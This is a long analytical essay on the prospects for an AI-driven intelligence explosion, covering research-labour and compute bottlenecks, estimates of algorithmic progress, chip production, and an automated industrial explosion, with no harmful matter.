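The ceilings of 2, 4 and 32 all assume that labour and compute are in balance today. In the online comments on Davidson's note, a critic argued that this assumption undermines the whole calculation. In the critic's example, only one person works on AI, slowly, but with all of today's chips. Someone in that world could apply the same formula with σ = 0.67 and conclude that unlimited researchers would speed up progress at most fourfold. That conclusion would be wrong, because the thousands of researchers in the real world make progress far more than four times as fast as one person could.

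The formula is also symmetrical, so it limits the gains from extra compute in the same way when labour is fixed. The critic estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by only three or four. If σ were well below 1, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and extra chips should be almost worthless. Companies should also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but they keep spending more.

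Davidson replied that the two inputs do look roughly balanced now, because companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers keep asking for more chips. In a world with one researcher, nobody would be asking for more chips, so nobody would assume the inputs were balanced. But he accepted that the historical argument is a strong one against low values of σ, at least if the second input is raw compute.

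This argument is weaker if the second input is frontier-size experiments. The number of these experiments has not grown by orders of magnitude, and a company has to spend more on compute every year just to keep that number from falling. The history of AI spending is therefore what we would expect if this version of the bottleneck account were true.

The critic gave another example, which applies to both versions. Suppose a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and the best of them were only as good as OpenAI's typical researcher. It would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of better and faster researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson thought this was probably the best argument against the frontier-size version. A defender could answer that the slow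 company, unlike OpenAI, would have more chips than it could use.

The example makes a ceiling of 2 hard to believe, because OpenAI's staff would have to be close to the best that any researchers could be. It is much weaker evidence against a ceiling of 30, which would leave plenty of room for better researchers but still eventually end the acceleration.

### Measuring the bottleneck

In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham judged that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, including experiments, was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still described Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution as inconclusive and listed three ways to get better data:

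1. AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, much as Ho and Whitfill proposed, though this would be expensive.
2. They could run the same experiment more cheaply with AI agents in place of people.
3. Cheapest of all, they could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

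The survey would show how much companies value each input, but very little about σ. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the staff makes research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.40 times if σ is 0.83 and 1.41 times if σ is 1. No manager could tell these apart. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 2, 10 and 32, which even a crude experiment could distinguish. A company can't hire that many people, but it can run that many agents, so the second option is both more informative and cheaper than the first. But it would measure σ only for those agents, which might be worse than people at working with little compute.

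Ho and Whitfill also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better data, because algorithms that depend on new data might not improve so easily through AI research alone. Researchers could also check existing records to see whether advances come mostly from the companies with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they work.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of the kind Ho and Whitfill describe, but some recent work with AI agents comes close. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs by the same coding agent using the same model. Runs that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. The extra compute may not have caused the higher scores, because the agent chose how much to use and may have used more when its search was already going well. The 95 runs that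 used less than a quarter of the budget still completed all 40 allowed experiments by using methods that needed less compute, so the runs differed in the size of their experiments rather than the number.

*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which researchers set the budget. An agent decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them, and has to stop when the money runs out. Repeating a task with different budgets would show how strongly results depend on compute. To estimate σ, researchers would also have to vary the amount of AI labour separately.

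Tests like these are tiny compared with the work of AI companies. The 40 chip-hours allowed in Jaffe and Sherburn's contest would cost about $80 at 2024 prices, while OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about $500 million. Small tests can show how well agents use a limited budget, but not whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu reach different answers depending on whether they assume this.

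## Have past software gains depended on growing compute?

The size of training runs could also limit software progress. Some methods save little compute in a small run but a lot in a large one. Training runs grew enormously during the years when software became more efficient, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have needed the extra chips. If so, estimates of r based on those years are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

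### Inferring efficiency from old models

Nobody observes software efficiency directly, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from the results of about 231 language models dating from 2012 to 2023. They used a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger model and more training text, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage every year. On the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient over the whole period, though growth in compute contributed more to their performance.

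This method treats an algorithm as equally helpful at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which algorithms change how steeply performance improves with scale, and these predicted new results almost as well. Both kinds of model fit the historical record, so the record isn't enough to tell which is right.

### The transformer's growing advantage

Experiments can provide better evidence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. For each innovation, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one.

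Most of the changes tested saved less than half the compute each. The tests covered activation functions (the simple formulas inside a network's units), ways of representing word order, methods of keeping signals within a stable range, schedules for the size of each training step, and the rules that update the model. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching to the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold total, but all the changes combined achieved only a 7.9-fold gain.

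The transformer is the design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. It largely replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and LSTMs of similar sizes. They found that the transformer's advantage increases with scale:

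| Scale of the comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Very small runs, about 10¹⁵ operations for the transformer | 7.9 times |
| Somewhat larger runs | 29 times |
| Typical notable models of 2017 | 77 times |
| Typical notable models of 2023, about 10²² operations | 352 times |

The advantage grows because the two designs follow different scaling laws. In both, the error falls towards a floor of about 1.9, which reflects the unpredictability of language. The part above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much compute for a transformer (2^(1/0.093)) and about 31,000 times as much for an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18, with no change to either design.

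The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. The 2023 figure lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assumes that the transformers were trained with the less efficient recipe common before 2022. Small errors in the exponents matter a lot at that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent up or down, their estimate of total progress from all innovations ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even though they held the curves to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap between the two.

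### Adding up the gains

The second innovation that depended on scale was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The mistake made little difference at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the two recommendations diverge as training runs grow, and by 2023 correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain.

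For models at the 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors:

1. The switch from LSTMs to transformers gives 352.
2. The new balance between model size and data gives 3.7.
3. Everything that helps equally at all scales gives 2.6. This includes a factor of 2, taken from other studies, for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each word.

The total is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the progress are naturally measured by their logarithms, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88 percent. Ho and colleagues found a total of 22,000, which is 6.5 times larger. Better data, which these experiments didn't test, could explain some of the difference.

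Even 88 percent may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models are 7 or 20 times more efficient, with gains that grow with compute. At least one kind of improvement seems to become less useful at scale. Filtering out poor training data helps small runs, but according to another paper that Forethought cites, it stops being worthwhile in sufficiently large ones. The case that most past gains in initial training depended on scale is strong, but it rests heavily on the transformer, which alone accounts for 72 percent of the reconstructed progress.

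### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply gains of roughly 3 to 4 times a year: the eight-month halving time, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of running open models. Other estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues list a figure of 10 times a year for the whole development process, taken from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A December 2025 post gives a still higher figure in its title, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

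| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, gains independent of scale | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all gains | Initial training, with growing runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole process, from the length of tasks AI completes | 3.5 times |
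| Epoch AI | Whole process | 10 times |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Catching up with existing models, including later training | 60 times |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates include. The first three rows cover only initial training (*pretraining*), in which a model learns to predict text. They omit fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the training that teaches models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run.

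The catch-up estimate is also a poor guide to how fast a leading company improves on its own best methods, which is the rate that matters for the software loop. A company matching an existing system knows the goal is achievable and can often copy the method.

The higher figures are also harder to check, because leading companies have published little about their training compute since 2024. Estimates from older data may also be wrong, because if the developers with the most compute also use the best algorithms, a statistical model can fail to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argues in a 2025 note that correcting for this could cut the estimated total progress by a factor of about ten.

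Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithms but increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. Measuring against an old baseline can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even after researchers have stopped finding better algorithms.

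### Dividing the credit between software and compute

The same problem affects attempts to split AI progress into a software share and a compute share. Whitfill and colleagues attempted such a split for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison shows how the time horizon responds to compute alone. Together with their model of AI progress, this implies that software multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 each year.

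Tadepalli turned this into a percentage. Software's continuous growth rate is 1.27 a year, and training compute's is 1.50, which is equivalent to growing 4.5-fold a year. Software's share of the combined rate is therefore 1.27 ÷ (1.27 + 1.50), or 46 percent. Uncertainty in the software rate gives a range of 31 to 71 percent, and two other datasets give 40 and 52 percent.

Software's 46 percent share of AI progress comes from a period when compute and software were both growing, and some of that share may have depended on the larger runs. AI would therefore not necessarily keep improving at 46 percent of its current pace if companies stopped adding chips. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, compute for experiments drives software progress, so halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of software. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and it may be too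 pessimistic.

### What happens to r when compute stops growing?

Using an earlier version of the results from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

Since r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, r would fall in the same proportion, to 7/13 of its value. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to about 1.0. The average that Chan and colleagues use would drop from 1.39 to about 0.75, and progress would slow down after full automation instead of accelerating. Some estimates shouldn't be corrected this way because they already include a similar reduction. Davidson and Houlden,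 for example, cut theirs from 3 to 1.7, almost the same proportion, because new scales of hardware would stop revealing easy improvements.

A stricter calculation counts only the gains that are independent of scale. Tadepalli puts these at 0.09 a year, compared with growth of 0.86 in research staff, which would make r about 0.1. This is too strict, because it excludes the gain from inventing the transformer. Switching from LSTMs to transformers yields a large gain even with a fixed supply of chips, though the gain is larger with more chips.

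The 13-month figure therefore depends on the choice of 10¹⁸ operations. If a company in 2012 had already owned enough chips for a 2023-sized run, never bought more, and made the same discoveries, its efficiency would still have risen about 3,360-fold. Fixed compute reduces the gain from a given set of discoveries only if the level is low. However, fixed compute could still make the discoveries harder to find.

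Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how gains could run out. Effective compute is normally A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. In their example, A counts only up to the level of T, so capability is min(A, T) × T. If a company's T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in algorithms adds nothing until the company gets more chips, even if it raises A to 1,000.

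### How much is left to find at today's scale?

Defenders of the software-only account can reply that compute would be fixed at a very high level. The largest training runs now use about 10²⁶ operations, 100 million times as many as in the 13-month calculation. In Forethought's account, growth in compute keeps making new sets of scale-dependent methods available, and researchers gradually explore each set. Training runs have grown so quickly that researchers have had little time to explore the newest sets. Even if compute stopped growing now, a very large AI workforce would still have many methods to find, perhaps including one as valuable as the transformer.

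Nobody knows how much those pools contain, so Forethought treats scale dependence as part of plausible arguments both for and against a software explosion. Scale dependence makes past progress at fixed compute look slower than people thought, but it also makes that progress a weaker guide to what researchers would find at a scale they have barely explored. The pools available at any one level of compute might still run out, in which case progress would surge and then slow until more chips arrived.

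Researchers would also have to recognise the good methods. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A method might do worse than the alternatives in small tests and better only in large runs, so a company that screened ideas only with small tests would discard it. The need for large tests makes the shortage of compute for experiments worse.

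The transformer is a more encouraging example. It was 7.9 times as efficient in the smallest comparison, and Gundlach and colleagues detected its steeper scaling law in final experiments that took three days on eight chips. They knew in advance which design to test, but AI researchers could run the same kind of comparison on thousands of candidates. The wide range of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolations suggests that such tests would be better for identifying promising methods than for predicting how much compute those methods would save at full scale.

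Research might also change direction if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of smaller runs, as some university laboratories do today. The public contest to train a small language model gives this idea some support, since the record time fell 32-fold although the task never got bigger. But part of that gain came from using the chips more fully rather than from needing less computation.

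## Can AI speed up chip design and chip production?

If a lack of computing power slows software progress, AI might help supply more by designing better chips or making more of them. Recent growth in computing power has come more from larger numbers of chips than from better designs.

### How fast computing power already grows

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

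A hardware explosion would have to be much faster than this. For chips alone to compress two years of growth at the present rate into six months, the computing power sold would have to double about every ten weeks.

In recent figures for Google's and Nvidia's AI chips, total computing power grew more through an increase in the number of chips than through improvements to each chip. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, from its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 percent in number and doubled in computing power, so the average chip was only about 21 percent more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2024, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold per quarter rose 4.7-fold and the computing power per chip rose 2.5-fold.

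Better chips also cost more. Nvidia's H100 has about 3.2 times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100, but Epoch AI puts its price at $25,000, compared with $12,000 for the A100. Computing power per dollar therefore rose only about 1.5-fold.

Counting arithmetic operations can understate progress, though. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its total computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure may matter more for the software loop, because AI systems that do research are agents.

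### From a new design to working chips

A better chip helps AI researchers only after it has passed through several stages:

1. Engineers design the circuits, which factories can start printing within weeks if they need no new manufacturing process.
2. Some improvements need a new process. The finest circuits depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns on silicon with very short wavelengths of light. Ord gives the design of a successor to EUV as an example of a feedback loop that takes decades.
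3. Manufacturers package the processors together with fast memory. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, not the production of the processors themselves, limited the supply of AI chips in 2025.
4. The new chips accumulate. Nvidia sold about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and about 790,000 H100s and H200s (a later version) in the third quarter of 2024. The first four quarters accounted for only 7 percent of the 3.6 million sold by the end of 2024.
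5. Developers adapt their software. New number formats, which let chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, took three to four years to spread widely, according to Epoch AI.

AI could help most with the first and last stages, which are mostly thinking and programming. It could also help with the other stages, but somebody still has to build the equipment and print the chips.

The H100's slow start makes the delay look longer than it is, because the chip went on sale before ChatGPT sharply increased demand for AI hardware. Nvidia sold about 200,000 of its later B200 chips in their first quarter. A new design can therefore reach wide use quickly when the factories are ready and customers are waiting, as they presumably would be during an intelligence explosion.

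### The returns to chip research

Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar, so r is about 5, compared with their middle estimate of 1.2 for software.

The history of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, supports a figure of this size. An OECD book summarises data from Bloom and colleagues, in which the doubling rate stayed constant for half a century while research effort grew nearly twentyfold. Over those fifty years, the transistor count doubled about 25 times and research effort doubled about 4.3 times. Dividing 25 by 4.3 gives an r of 5.8.

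The twentyfold increase in effort is evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it was small compared with the roughly 30-million-fold rise in transistor counts over the same period.

AI might not get the same returns from thinking alone, because the research inputs in the estimate of 5 include laboratories, equipment and test chips as well as engineers' work. Davidson and colleagues accept that counting only cognitive work would lower the figure, as would getting closer to physical limits, but they still expect r to be above 1. Some of the fall in the price of computing also came from experience in making chips, which researchers can't gain by thinking.

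Suppose thinking has a weight of 30 percent in chip research, and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and everything else is 1. If AI increases only the thinking, r falls from 5 to 1.5. It would fall below 1 if thinking had a weight of less than 20 percent. The chip technology loop starts with a much larger margin above 1 than the software loop, but nobody has measured how much of that margin depends on physical experiments.

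### Solomonoff's example

The best-known model of the chip technology loop is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff started from a slower pace and included the cost of buying the machines. He expected the cost of computing to halve every four years while people did the research, and every two years once an equally large community of artificial researchers joined them.

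His model consists of two equations:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price. A is (ln 2)/4, which makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size. As computing gets cheaper, a dollar buys more artificial researchers, who then make computing cheaper still.

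In this model, the scientific community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive level of spending, R. This takes under 5 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the explosion take only about five times as long. Solomonoff expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years, though he did not take the infinity literally.

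In the second equation, each doubling of x takes the same amount of research as the last (β = 0 in the Jones equation), which is a generous assumption. The table shows what happens to the simple two-year version of the example if ideas get harder to find, and if AI can supply only part of the research effort.

| Assumption | First four doublings (years) | Time to ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get no harder to find | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
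| r = 5, and AI supplies every research input | 2.0, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 | 4.7 years |
| r = 5, but AI supplies only thinking, with a weight of 30% | 2.0, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 | 15 years |
| No feedback | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 20 years |

Rising difficulty hardly matters when r is 5, because each doubling still takes only 57 percent as long as the last. The need for physical research matters much more. In the third row, r is 1.5, so progress accelerates, but the acceleration saves only five years out of twenty.

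A large software explosion beforehand would change this. If the AI workforce started out a thousand times as large as the human one, research in the third row would go about eight times as fast (1,000^0.3). The ten doublings would take under two years, and the first would take three months. Researchers would then design new chips faster than factories could replace the old ones, so manufacturing would limit the rate of progress.

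### AI systems that design chips

Engineers have used software to design chips for decades, and Chan and colleagues point out that better chips power better design tools. This feedback loop hasn't caused an intelligence explosion because people still do much of the work.

The most disputed case of AI in chip design is a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and error where to place large blocks such as memory on a chip. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts. Google used the system in designing its TPUs.

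In 2023, a team at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older algorithms and a commercial tool often did better. The Google researchers objected that the team had used much less computing power and had not first trained the system on other chips. *Nature* added a clarification in 2024 but did not retract the paper. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that the system works well enough for real chips. It doesn't show whether the system beats the best conventional tools, and placing blocks is only one step in designing a chip.

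A later case is less controversial, but the gain was smaller. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found unnecessary bits that could be removed from an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming TPU. Google's engineers checked the change and adopted it.

In both cases, AI improved a well-defined part of a chip design that software can score. These results don't show how much faster a whole generation of chips would arrive if AI did all the design work, which is the figure the chip technology loop depends on.

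### Machines that build machines

The chip production loop would make industry self-replicating. If a set of machines can make a complete copy of itself in a year, there will be two sets after one year, four after two and about a thousand after ten. Ordinary industry can't grow like this because it also needs more workers, who can't be manufactured.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots run factories by themselves, and finally much smaller machines build things at the scale of molecules. The second stage matters most here, and its speed can be estimated from economic data.

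In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A robot needs steel and motors, the steel needs ore and furnaces, and the furnaces need more steel. Binder combined these requirements with data on each industry's equipment and assumed that robots and computers replaced the human workers. He then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

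The estimated doubling time is about a year, even with the production methods of 2017. Most of the investment goes to machinery, metals and buildings, and robots are a small part of the cost. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock could do $260,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run at the pace of a national emergency | 1.2 years |
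| Factories run every hour of the week | 9 months |
| Emergency pace, with some output going to consumers | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week, with some output going to consumers | 1.2 years |

These figures come from the technical version of the argument, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, and account for declining ore quality and construction delays but not for new technology. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder lets producers choose cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other methods that suit fast growth, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

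The maximum rate also takes time to reach. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools, so Binder expects overall production to take several years to double once AI can do all human work. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The number of AI chips Nvidia sold per quarter doubled about every 12 months between 2022 and 2024, which is about as fast as Binder's automated economy would grow. The chip industry grew this fast by drawing money, materials and factory space from the rest of the world, and it can't do that indefinitely. For example, if AI chips take up 15 percent of the most advanced factories, converting the rest would allow fewer than three further doublings. Self-replicating industry could at first only match the present pace, but it could sustain that pace for much longer.

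### What sets the doubling time?

Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines makes 80 cents' worth of new machines a year, after allowing for wear. With no delays, capacity would grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. If new machines take L years to start work, those starting today date from when the economy was e^(−gL) times its current size, where g is the growth rate, so g = 0.8 × e^(−gL).

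| Average delay | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 27 months |

The delay is roughly half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. These delays are reasonable for ordinary factories, since Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Chip factories take years, so they belong further down the table unless AI makes construction much faster.

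A reader argued in a comment on Binder's technical article that doubling the production of the most advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips account for a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long delays by building more factories at once. The reader doubted that extra money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings.

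The reader's objection seems stronger than Binder's reply, at least for AI. An input-output table measures a bottleneck by its cost, but a cheap part can hold up everything else if nobody can make it faster. ASML, for example, is the only company that makes EUV machines. Binder's data don't capture this because the model gives each detailed industry the average equipment needs of a broader group. He also acknowledges that he hasn't investigated the chip industry in detail. The whole economy might therefore double every year while the supply of advanced chips grows more slowly.

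Another reader suggested that manufacturers could make more less-advanced chips, which don't need EUV. This would relieve the shortage of lithography machines, though each unit of computing power would take more silicon and electricity.

Robots would also be scarce at first. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The number had been doubling every six months, but from a small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Production of the robotic arms that factories already use, about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

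The scarcest components are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. A humanoid needs about six of one type, and factories worldwide make about 3 million of that type a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, and making them doesn't require clean rooms.

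Denain and Rivière also looked at how quickly industries have expanded in emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. The American synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing, despite massive government funding. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume that people build the robots. Robots that helped build other robots could speed up production, but only after the first few waves.

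Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Copper is among the more worrying metals, because the average ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. But mining makes up only about 1 percent of the automated economy's output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder calculates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is the exception, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would bring the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

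Some critics object that growth needs customers, and one reader of Binder's article asked who would buy a car every other day. Consumers need not buy the extra output if its owners want more factories, data centres or weapons. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high. Even if they reinvested only half their output, the economy would double every 20 months.

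All of this depends on robots being able to do nearly every physical job. Binder argues that an AI capable of all remote work could also control a robot, and that a few remaining human tasks would do little to limit production. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task, which is doubtful for something like maintaining lithography machines.

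Binder thinks economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and he concedes that they may be right about that. His calculation shows how fast a fully automated economy could grow, but not how likely one is or when it might arrive.

### Power and money

Until robots can build factories, the supply of computing power depends on electricity and investment from the ordinary economy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers AI chips that would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, not counting the servers and buildings around them. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the total at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

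Power has not yet stopped companies from building larger sites. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But if the number of chips keeps doubling every year and each uses as much power as before, AI's demand for electricity will also double every year. Even in Binder's automated economy, the first doubling of the electricity supply takes about four years. So AI would have to take a growing share of the supply, or chips would have to become more efficient.

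Money may run short sooner. In data that Epoch AI published in 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every 13 months. Five more years of growth at those rates would require about 25 times as much spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep expanding at the same pace.

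## What happens when software, hardware and the economy feed one another?

Better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI systems that do research, and both bring in money that pays for more research and more chips. A calculation for one feedback loop leaves these links out because it treats everything outside the loop as fixed. With the links included, two loops that would each fade alone may accelerate together.

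### Two weak loops

The table gives invented strengths for the links between software and chips. Each number is the percentage by which a technology's yearly improvement rises when the technology at the top of the column gets 1 percent better.

| | 1% better software | 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly improvement in chips | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Suppose software is growing at a continuous rate of 12 percent a year and chips at 10 percent. With no links between them, the amount software improves each year grows by 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 percent. That is slower than software itself is growing, so its percentage growth rate falls. The growth rate of chips falls too, because their yearly improvement grows by only 0.7 × 10 = 7 percent. With the cross-links, yearly improvement grows by 9.6 + 0.3 × 10 = 12.6 percent for software and 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 percent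 for chips. Each is now higher than the technology's own growth rate, so both growth rates rise.

The four numbers form a *feedback matrix*. Repeatedly multiplying a pair of growth rates by this matrix eventually scales both rates by the same factor each time, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Growth can sustain its own acceleration if this eigenvalue is above 1. Here it is 0.75 + √(0.05² + 0.3²), or about 1.05, but it would be 0.8 without the cross-links.

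In a simpler test from Cunningham and colleagues, two sectors that would each fade alone accelerate together if the product of their cross-links is larger than the product of the amounts by which their own loops fall short of 1. Here the shortfalls are 0.2 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The cross-links multiply to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the pair accelerates. The links have to run both ways, because if better software improved chip design but better chips did nothing for software research, the product of the cross-links would be zero and software would fade as before.

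Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the r values of different loops, which is a special case of this test. Adding them works when better software and better chips help both kinds of research equally. In the example, r would be 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, for a total of 1.1.

Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast explosion. The next table shows how long growth takes to become infinite for different cross-links, with the two loops' own strengths fixed at 0.8 and 0.7.

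| Strength of each cross-link | Largest eigenvalue | Software starts at 12% a year, chips at 10% | Software starts by tripling every year, chips by growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Never | Never |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 167 years | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 36 years | 4 years |

The starting rates in the last column are close to recent rates for software efficiency and for the computing power of chips sold. At those rates, a modest change in the links makes the difference between an explosion within a few years and none.

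In practice, the links in these feedback loops may be weak. Cunningham and colleagues apply the matrix to two kinds of software progress, cheaper training and cheaper running of AI. Cheaper running gives a company more AI researchers, who could then make training cheaper. But when METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so the evidence is thin, but if extra agents stop finding improvements, cheaper running will no longer lead to cheaper training and the loop will stop.

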